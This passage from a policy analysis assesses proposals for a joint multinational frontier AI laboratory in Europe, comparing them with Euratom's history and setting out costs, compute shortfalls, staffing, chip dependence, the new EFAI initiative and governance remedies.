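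The proposal also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it.

Members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. For comparison, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says training runs a hundred times that size are possible by 2030. Countries that stayed outside but respected the limit would get cheap access to some models and a share of the profits. Members would exclude countries that broke the limit from trade in AI.

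Forethought wants the monopoly for safety reasons. With no close competitor, the project could stop for a few months at a dangerous point. To get far enough ahead, it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would make AI advance faster at first, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control later.

The United States has little obvious reason to agree to the proposal while its own companies are ahead. Its allies could offer to share the cost and threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. They could also threaten to build a rival laboratory, so the bridge-power plan might be useful as a bargaining tool even if they never carried it out. The author expects such threats to work mainly if governments come to believe that AGI is close, and describes the proposal as unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its details.

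*Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a less demanding version, in which the United States and its allies would partner with companies and pool money for the large computing clusters that frontier training needs. This arrangement could replace the allies' national computing projects or add to them.

### Why supporters think pooling would work

Abecassis and colleagues start by distinguishing the cost of training a model from the cost of using it. The cost of use rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Training costs the same whether one country uses the model or twenty do, so countries that train similar models separately each pay the full cost, while a group pays it once.

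They project how much the most expensive projects will cost:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Staying at the frontier costs much more than one training run, because each generation of models takes several runs and many failed experiments. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that no bridge power could stay there alone without something like a war economy. A group of bridge powers could do so together. The €25 billion that Petropoulos and colleagues set aside for data centers would pay for the leading cluster of 2028, if the projection is right.

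The projection may well be too low. Abecassis and colleagues extended past trends, in which the cost of a run grew 2.4 times a year and the cost of a cluster 1.9 times, and they warn that this method is unreliable. They cite another forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* puts the growth in the cost of developing a model at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, from the same starting point, the leading run of 2028 would cost about $21 billion, three times as much as in the table. The leading run of 2030 would cost about $38 billion if costs grew 2.4 times a year and $250 billion if they grew 3.5 times, and Forethought expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

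Even at the lowest of these rates, staying at the frontier is much harder than reaching it once. If the cost of the leading cluster grows by a factor of 1.9 each year, a cluster that matches the leader in 2028 will have cost only a little over a quarter as much as the leader in 2030. Petropoulos and colleagues say that AI chips last about four years and that their €30–35 billion would pay only for the first round of programs. They want governments to make long commitments, and they cite CERN, whose members promise to pay for at least seven years.

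In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Pataki and Reddel argue for starting soon because rising costs will make catching up more expensive every year. That is a good reason not to wait if the members are willing to keep paying, but a reason not to start if they aren't.

### How much computing there is to pool

Existing computing capacity would not be enough. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips in October 2025, and China had 231,000. The six G7 members other than the United States had 79,000 between them, about 7 percent of the American figure.

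Abecassis and colleagues therefore rely on planned capacity, above all five European "gigafactories" that they expected by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialized chips. These would have made a considerable difference, because a single one could host a large training run.

Location is another difficulty. As Uppsala University (2026) notes, training a frontier model used to require huge numbers of chips in one place, and no single European site could supply enough power for them. Abecassis and colleagues think networks of data centers in several countries could share some of the training, though they accept that a concentrated cluster will keep a small advantage.

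The partnership would still buy its chips from the United States. Abecassis and colleagues don't want it to rent foreign data centers for long, but they say in a note that their plan assumes continued access to hardware that American companies largely control.

### Staff and the advantages of a late start

Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as being from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. They hope that good salaries, large computers and a public mission would bring many of them home. They also suggest that Meta, despite having plenty of compute and data, fell behind the leading companies partly because it had too few top researchers.

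The figure of 87 is not very informative, because it includes people born in, say, France or India who have spent their whole careers in California. It also doesn't indicate how many of these people would move. But some researchers dislike the secrecy and commercial pressure of the big companies, and the Centre for Future Generations thinks a non-profit laboratory could free them from the rule of "release or perish".

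Other supporters argue that a late entrant can save money by learning from those ahead. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Mistral, a French one, built models that came fairly close to the best for much less money. Petropoulos and colleagues think newcomers gained a chance when progress came to depend less on training models to imitate huge amounts of human writing and more on rewarding them for good answers. Most training data is also public, and members could split the cost of the rest, such as data labeled by experts.

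These examples show that a laboratory with less money can get close to the frontier. They are weaker evidence that it can stay there, because Abecassis and colleagues rank both companies' models below the best. Both companies also set their own programs without needing several governments to agree.

The open-weight models that a newcomer could learn from also weaken the case for building a laboratory. Anyone can download and adapt these models, so governments could use them and save the cost of a laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues say the best open models trail the closed ones by about three months on some tasks and by more than six months overall, a lag that many governments might accept.

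Abecassis and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on models that others release. Licenses can forbid military or commercial uses. Countries at the frontier may stop companies from releasing models once the models become dangerous enough, as they restricted nuclear technology. AI may also start to do much of AI research. The leaders would then improve faster, and a gap of a few months would become much larger.

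The argument about access restrictions is probably the strongest, because a government would lose access just when it mattered most. But it is a better argument for keeping an emergency capacity to train good models than for trying to match the frontier every year. A partnership that stayed a few months behind could still guarantee its members a model that nobody could take away.

The supporters also argue that even if the laboratory never reached the frontier, its members would have trained engineers, useful data and computing centers, and a stronger position in negotiations with the United States and China. The engineers at Ispra had taken a similar view of ORGEL.

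An article in Gulf Times makes a less ambitious proposal for an "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft manufacturer. A laboratory owned by governments and companies would train general models and give them away for others to adapt. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) discuss a joint laboratory mainly as a response to the risks of highly advanced AI. However, Uppsala University points out that a public laboratory would not automatically be more careful than a private one. It would only allow its members to choose a different strategy.

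### CERN, Intelsat and Euratom as models

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, not scientific or military ones. This is an objection to the comparison with CERN that supporters like to make. Intelsat was founded to own and run a global satellite communications system, and had to earn money from its customers. CERN's failed attempt at joint fusion research, which raised worries about patents, supports the objection.

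Euratom gets much less attention. Abecassis and colleagues list CERN, Airbus, Intelsat, the Human Genome Project and the ITER fusion experiment as precedents, but not Euratom. Petropoulos and colleagues include Euratom among six legal models that another organization, The Good Lobby, compared for them. That comparison covers what each legal form allows and does not discuss ORGEL.

They decided against a new intergovernmental organization because it would take too long to set up. They preferred a joint undertaking, a body that the EU can create with governments and companies. JET had the same form under the Euratom Treaty. A joint undertaking can hire on its own terms and include countries outside the EU.

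A multinational body can also start quickly. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys Europe's public supercomputers, was operating ten months after the European Commission proposed it. But it adopted the EU's rigid staff rules when it could have written its own. The EU's auditors reported in 2024 that it had added only 21 people, for a total of 36, which EuroHPC blamed on a shortage of specialists and of administrators to recruit them.

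### What governments have paid for so far

Most public money for AI in Europe goes to computers rather than to a laboratory. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories and called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI" (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris Action Summit*). The fund was part of InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. The Commission also promised a European AI Research Council to pool resources (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative*, 2025).

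Much of the €200 billion has to come from companies. A group of about 70 firms said investors were ready to provide €150 billion, but *Can EU's €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the group gave it no details and that EU officials declined to discuss progress.

The EU did not ask for bids to build the gigafactories until 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Abecassis and colleagues had expected five to be working by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. According to Loupia's *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (2026), 18 countries support the plan, the EU is providing €5 billion, and the organizers hope to raise more than €30 billion in total.

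That is about what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted for their laboratory. But the seven sites would get an average of a little over €4 billion, less than half the projected cost of the leading cluster of 2027. Many scientists and companies would also share the sites. Petropoulos and colleagues had already objected that the AI Factories, an earlier network of smaller EU computing centers, were too spread out and lacked their own research strategy.

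The supercomputers have also taken longer than supporters hoped. JUPITER, in Germany, has 24,000 AI chips and is among the world's ten most powerful computers. But Alice Recoque, Europe's second machine of its class, was due in France in 2026 and will now arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

Governments are funding joint research on a smaller scale. RAISE, a "virtual institute" that links existing researchers and data, has €107 million from the EU's research budget, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* describes a project in which a dozen universities and several companies are working together on open language models in 35 languages.

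Industrial programs are larger. In September 2026, nineteen EU countries started one that should put more than €10 billion into industrial AI, according to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). The Dutch government paper *IPCEI AI Value Chain* (RVO, 2026) lists a "sovereign foundation model", a general model for others to build on, as one part of the program. In November the EU announced plans to invest €50 billion in AI and quantum computing (CNA, *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing*, 2026).

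### The European Future AI Initiative

The closest thing to a multinational AI laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which is only a few days old. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French president's announcement, describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. The seven countries include every founding member of Euratom except Belgium.

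EFAI seems to have grown out of the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the European Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The initiative was also meant to be a non-profit with public and private funding. If EFAI is the same project, it started at least eight months late.

Private backers have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the governments have yet to decide exactly how much each will contribute.

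One billion euros is about 3 percent of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought necessary for three years. The private money comes to €160 million a year, less than the projected cost of a single leading training run in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations welcomed the plan for the Frontier AI Initiative, but it also cited an estimate that only organizations with billion-dollar budgets could train frontier models from 2027.

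The public computing time could be worth much more than the cash. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written news summary, puts it at 100 million chip-hours a year. If that is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously, a little under half of JUPITER. This would be generous for a research institute but far too little to match the leading models by the usual training methods.

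EFAI's planners seem to have chosen their research with this in mind. Le Fil IA reports that the laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. EFAI could still reach the frontier if one of these turned out to be much better than today's designs, but its members would need far more compute to develop it before American or Chinese companies copied the idea.

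## Whether a joint AI laboratory would meet Euratom's difficulties

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026), a skeptic, gives one of the most detailed budgets for a multinational frontier laboratory. It comes to about $500 billion over four years, roughly 400 times EFAI's initial funding.

The essay appeared in June 2026, days after the American government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading AI model. The government was worried about cybersecurity at home, and other countries lost access as a side effect. Leicht reasons that if the best models are that important and American policy is that unpredictable, a group of democracies might need a frontier model of its own. But Leicht does not expect governments to pay for one, and says readers can take the plan as a proposal or as a demonstration that the idea would never work.

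### The skeptics' case

Leicht thinks a cheaper laboratory that stayed slightly behind the frontier would be nearly pointless. If the United States cut off access to the best models, second-best ones would not replace them. If access stayed open, the members could buy American models.

*Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, which Grimm co-wrote the same month, argues that a slightly better model can bring a much larger payoff in lawsuits, trading and competition between firms, so "the second mover earns nothing". Mistral's revenue was less than 1 percent of Anthropic's. The essay also cites Meta, which was going to spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than the $114 billion Germany spends on defense. Meta had offered researchers more than $100 million each and was still failing to catch up. A European laboratory would have to do better than Meta with less money and several governments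 in charge.

Other critics doubt that Europe needs its own frontier models. In *The smart second mover*, Saa-Requejo calls a "sovereign" AI a costly mistake, partly because the profits may go to chipmakers or to companies that use AI, and partly because energy costs two to three times as much in Europe as in the United States. Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, argues that the rules a developer follows matter more than its nationality, and that Europe can gain more by adopting AI than by developing it.

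*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a laboratory built to catch up would do little for safety, and that the version that might help, a merger of all the leading companies during a pause in AI development, is unrealistic. The essay calls instead for an international treaty with limits on dangerous AI, followed by an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. In the discussion below the essay, the author predicts that without a pause a new laboratory would stay two or three generations of models behind.

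A commenter on the blog Silicon Continent, who claims to have co-written a proposal for a "CERN for AI", no longer favors a publicly funded attempt to compete at the frontier, but still thinks Europe should build more compute. Those who favor such an attempt are unhappy with what governments have done so far. *Science|Business' The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

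### Money

The Six could have paid for a joint reactor by moving money out of their national nuclear programs. The likely members of a joint AI laboratory have much less money in national AI programs that they could redirect to it.

| | Billion dollars a year | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI, as proposed | 11–13 | The whole laboratory, for three years |
| Anthropic, at its rate of spring 2026 | 22 | Compute only |
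| Leicht's laboratory | 125 | The whole laboratory, for four years |
| Meta, 2026 | 135–145 | All capital spending |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | 720–740 | All capital spending |

The company totals come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, they invest the equivalent of the CERN for AI proposal's three-year budget in a little over two weeks.

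Capital spending overstates what a laboratory would have to match, because these companies also serve billions of users and rent computers to other firms. Anthropic is a better comparison because it mainly develops and sells models. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), a report on the company's stock-market filing. That rate of spending is nearly twice that of the CERN for AI budget, and it leaves out salaries.

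Leicht expects a joint laboratory to need about as much compute as one large American developer has already scheduled. That is some 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. Buying and housing the chips would cost $275–300 billion. Another $80 billion would go to households, industries and regions that might otherwise turn against the project, and $65 billion to staff. Most of the remaining budget would go to buying existing AI companies and renting computers until the laboratory's own were ready.

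Leicht describes these figures as guesses, and some are inconsistent. For example, 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year would cost $3–5 billion over four years, but the budget allows $10 billion. Corrections of this size hardly affect the total, which depends mainly on the chips. If Leicht's figures for the chips are right, the laboratory would cost more each year than Germany spends on defense.

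Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five American cloud companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. *Epoch AI's Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of a single family of chips, Google's TPUs, were equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 25 times the total that Abecassis and colleagues counted a year earlier in all the G7 countries except the United States. Hardly any of these countries are paying for a model now, so pooling would prevent little duplicate spending.

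Euratom's main rivals were state programs, whereas the leading AI companies have to earn back what they spend. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, about two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand. If investors lost confidence, companies would have to cut back, and a laboratory with secure public funding could then buy chips and hire people more cheaply. Governments might, however, lose interest at the same time, as they did in nuclear power when oil became cheap.

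### What three lost years would cost

Leny estimated that Euratom lost three years on ESSOR. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales grow about 16-fold in three years. If a laboratory planned to buy 1 percent of the computing power sold in one quarter but bought the same amount three years late, its purchase would be only about 0.06 percent of quarterly sales by then.

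This measures the whole industry and not any one laboratory. The leading company may grow faster or slower than the market, and a late buyer gets newer chips, which do more for the same money. Other measures give very different results:

| Measure | Growth | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the leading cluster, as Abecassis and colleagues project it | 1.9-fold a year | 7-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year | 16-fold |
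| Computing power of the largest AI data center | Doubles every seven months | 35-fold |
| Computation in the largest language-model training runs | 5-fold a year | 125-fold |

The cost of the leading cluster is probably the best guide for a laboratory with a fixed budget, because it accounts for improvements in chips. Even by that measure, a budget that could buy the leading cluster would cover only a seventh of the cost of the leading cluster three years later. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales is slowing, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. If sales only doubled every year, they would grow eightfold in three years.

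The EU's gigafactories show how quickly a plan can fall behind. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* described their planned size, more than 100,000 advanced processors each, as roughly equal to what the leading companies were then operating. The EU announced the fund for them in February 2025 and wants them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews. Epoch AI estimates that one data center, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips and cost $35 billion. The EU hopes to raise about that much for all seven gigafactories. The gigafactories will have newer chips than the H100 by 2028, but so will the leading companies.

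Estimates of how many chips a competitive laboratory needs have grown in the same way. Pataki and Reddel thought a laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete by 2026. Each superchip contains two Blackwell chips, so their estimate was about 400,000 chips, less than a seventh of what Leicht now thinks necessary.

Delay might matter less in AI because customers can change models within days. A power company that ordered a light-water station in 1966 would not replace it with an ORGEL reactor in 1970, but a company using one AI model can switch to a better one. A late laboratory would therefore still have potential customers if it caught up.

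A joint laboratory might be unable to catch up, however, because the leading companies use their own models, including unreleased ones, to do research. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Reactor manufacturers learned from each station they built, but they could not use one reactor to help design the next.

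A new laboratory would have no such model at first. Leicht's proposal sets aside $3 billion to rent foreign AI agents during the first 18 months, but notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones. If American companies agreed to rent out their agents, the laboratory would have help with engineering work that Euratom, which was short of engineers, never had. If they refused, each month of delay would set the laboratory back more than the one before.

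Grimm accepts that AI research may not keep speeding up in this way. Google sells millions of chips to Anthropic instead of giving them to its own researchers, which suggests Google expects less AI progress over the next few years than Anthropic does. If progress slowed, other laboratories could catch up.

A joint laboratory would also not necessarily lose three years. In *Research Professional News' ‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), Matteo Cinelli, a computer scientist in Rome, warned of the usual "fragmentation and bureaucracy", problems that Ispra also had. Yet Leicht points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months during the energy crisis of 2022. Companies have delays too. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

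### National champions and American salaries

Euratom's members kept their own reactor programs, and the members of an AI laboratory would have similar reasons to keep their own AI companies. Leicht proposes spending around $25 billion to buy out about half of the AI sector in the member countries, including Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, and absorbing the companies' staff without preserving their organizations. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that Mistral would resist being merged into a joint project. A commenter on Silicon Continent thinks a state-funded competitor would probably harm Mistral and then collapse.

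France could therefore find itself in West Germany's position in the 1960s, paying for a public laboratory that competes with a company it wants to protect. More recently, in 2005, France and Germany began to build a search engine, Quaero, to compete with Google. They disagreed, and the Germans left to start their own project, Theseus. Both projects had ended by 2013.

But the CEA had far more money and experience than Euratom, whereas Europe's AI companies are small compared with the budgets of even the cheaper proposals for a joint laboratory. A well-funded joint laboratory could probably outbid them for staff. Its strongest competitors would be American companies, which an agreement among the members could not restrain.

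Leicht wants most of the engineers to come from those companies, because they would bring unpublished methods. They would lose company shares by leaving, so the laboratory would have to pay them cash instead. Seven founders would need hundreds of millions of dollars each, and compensating the whole staff for their lost shares would cost at least $10 billion. Leicht expects engineers to bring less of this knowledge as companies keep their teams more separate, which is another reason against delay.

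JET could guarantee scientists their old jobs back because its partners were the laboratories those scientists came from. OpenAI or Google would have no reason to make the same guarantee to researchers who left for a joint AI laboratory.

The United States could also draw away whole countries. Leicht thinks it might offer one member large data centers and exemptions from export controls in return for leaving, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Grimm adds that eastern European governments depend on American troops to deter Russia and might give way under American pressure. The American offer of enriched uranium in the 1950s was a friendlier form of such influence.

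### Who would use the model

ORGEL never had a customer like Canada's Ontario Hydro. Leicht expects a joint laboratory to sell first to the members' governments and to companies with strict security needs. For the laboratory to win more users, governments might have to favor its model by law. Leicht admits this would be a disaster if the model were poor, because companies would have to work with inferior tools. Grimm opposes "Buy European" rules for the same reason.

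Trying a new model is much less risky than ordering a new type of power station, so the laboratory would find its first users more easily than Euratom could have. It would also lose them more easily, because an office that dislikes the joint model could go back to an American one the same afternoon, whereas Ontario Hydro had to keep its reactors for decades. Grimm says that people who had used Fable found its predecessor painful even for tasks where the older model had once seemed helpful.

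The EU has partly recognized the need for a reliable customer. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money for the gigafactories as guaranteed demand for projects meant to be mainly commercial. Euratom guaranteed no such demand for its reactor. But the gigafactories sell computing time, which customers can use for any model.

The Fable shutdown may have created some demand for a dependable model, even if it is not the best. Freely available models already meet part of that demand. In Epoch AI's October comparison, the best of them were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity.

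### Where the computers would go

Governments and companies are already competing to host Europe's gigafactories. The EU raised the number of sites to seven after strong interest in the first round, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain were backing plans for the largest ones.

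Dividing the planned €10 billion of public investment among the EU's seven AI gigafactories leaves about €1.4 billion for each (ABC News, *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026), but the Commission estimates that each needs at least €4–5 billion. Private investors are supposed to provide most of the difference. When the bidding opened in July 2026, only about €1 billion of the whole plan was firmly committed (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026).

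This resembles how Euratom's research center came to have four sites, although it has not yet led to a quarrel like the one over JET. Seven sites may also suit a service for companies all over Europe, but they would suit a laboratory less well because it needs to concentrate its compute on a few large models. Pataki and Reddel wanted no more than five sites for their laboratory.

A single site would be difficult to power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will use 5 gigawatts if current trends continue, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Leicht would choose places with spare electricity, such as Scandinavia, Spain, Portugal and France, and add a few more hosts for political reasons. The laboratory would also have offices in several cities, which would help with recruitment and make the project less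 dependent on any one country.

Members without a site could still benefit, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing. In the 1960s, France told Euratom's smaller members to expect knowledge instead of contracts, but knowledge about reactors was little use to a country without a reactor industry. Any member with enough chips could run a joint AI model immediately. This should make fair return easier to settle than it was for ORGEL, though data centers also give their hosts tax revenue and some control over the project, which members receiving only a copy would not get.

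Copies of the laboratory's model would create a problem that Euratom did not have. Anyone who stole one would have the product of the entire investment, and a country that left the laboratory could keep using its own copy. Sharing the model more freely would make it harder to protect.

### Dependence on American chips

Natural uranium offered Euratom an alternative to American fuel, but a joint AI laboratory has no similar alternative to American chips. Stan notes that the gigafactories will also depend on these chips, even though the EU presents the gigafactory plan as a step toward independence.

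Leicht thinks the United States would probably restrict chip sales to a project that aimed to match American companies. In response, the members could threaten to withhold equipment that those companies need, above all the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing advanced chips. Nvidia, which wants as many customers as possible, might then lobby Washington on the laboratory's behalf. Leicht calls this a very risky bet because it would use up most of the members' bargaining power on a single project.

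The members would still be in a stronger position than the Six, who had nothing the American enrichment industry needed. An embargo would also take longer to harm the laboratory. A reactor stops when it runs out of fuel, but a laboratory could keep using its existing chips for perhaps four years, though its rivals would be buying better ones.

American companies also worry about supply. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and could keep scarce chips for themselves. But they have invested in Anthropic and buy its models, so they have reasons to keep supplying it. Grimm wants Europe to protect itself the same way, by becoming too important a customer to cut off, which would not require a joint laboratory.

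### Remedies and their price

Several rules could protect a joint laboratory from problems that hurt Euratom. Each would require its members to give something up:

| Remedy | Difficulty it answers | Earlier example | Cost to the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own revenue, from a levy | Yearly fights over the budget | European Coal and Steel Community | Parliaments lose control of a charge that may have to keep rising |
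| One main site, or very few | Slow building and scattered contracts | CERN, JET | Most members pay for data centers in other countries |
| Majority votes | Vetoes and long negotiations | CERN | A country may have to pay for a decision it opposed |
| A limit on members' rival work | Loss of staff and contracts to national champions | Urenco | Members have nothing to fall back on if the laboratory fails |
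| Contributions that members cannot take back | Members leaving under pressure | Urenco's first ten years | New governments inherit spending they cannot cut |
| A promise to use the model | Lack of customers | Ontario Hydro's orders for CANDU | Public services may have to use a worse model |

A laboratory could in theory earn revenue by selling access to its models, as Anthropic does. But it would earn little until its models reached the frontier, and by then it would have spent most of its money. It would need a levy or a long commitment of public funding for the first several years.

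Majority voting and locked-in contributions work best together. A country that loses an important vote may want to leave, so Leicht proposes that members forfeit their investment if they pull out early. Governments will be more careful about joining if they can be outvoted and would lose their investment by leaving, so these rules might produce a smaller but steadier group. Euratom's six governments would not even let a majority move money between budget headings.

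The limit on rival work would burden some members far more than others. Portugal could agree easily because it has no frontier company to give up, but France would have to restrict Mistral. Urenco's partners found it easier to accept a ban because each knew roughly what the others were contributing, whereas France would be giving up a working company for a promise. It might want the main site in return, and it would be safer to agree on that at the start than during construction.

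Independent managers could prevent some of the interference that slowed ESSOR. Petropoulos and colleagues base part of their structure on ARPA-style agencies, American research funders whose program managers have unusual freedom. In Leicht's plan, each member would appoint a senior official to handle all contact between its government and the laboratory but take no part in the technical work. Ministers would have to give up steering contracts to their own countries. They would also have less warning of mistakes, which an independent laboratory could still make, as the Euratom Commission did with ECO.

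None of these rules would secure a supply of chips or close a gap of hundreds of billions of dollars. Including the United States would help with both, but the other members would probably have to let it control most decisions, as they would under Forethought's plan. They would also still depend on the US government, which shut down Fable 5.
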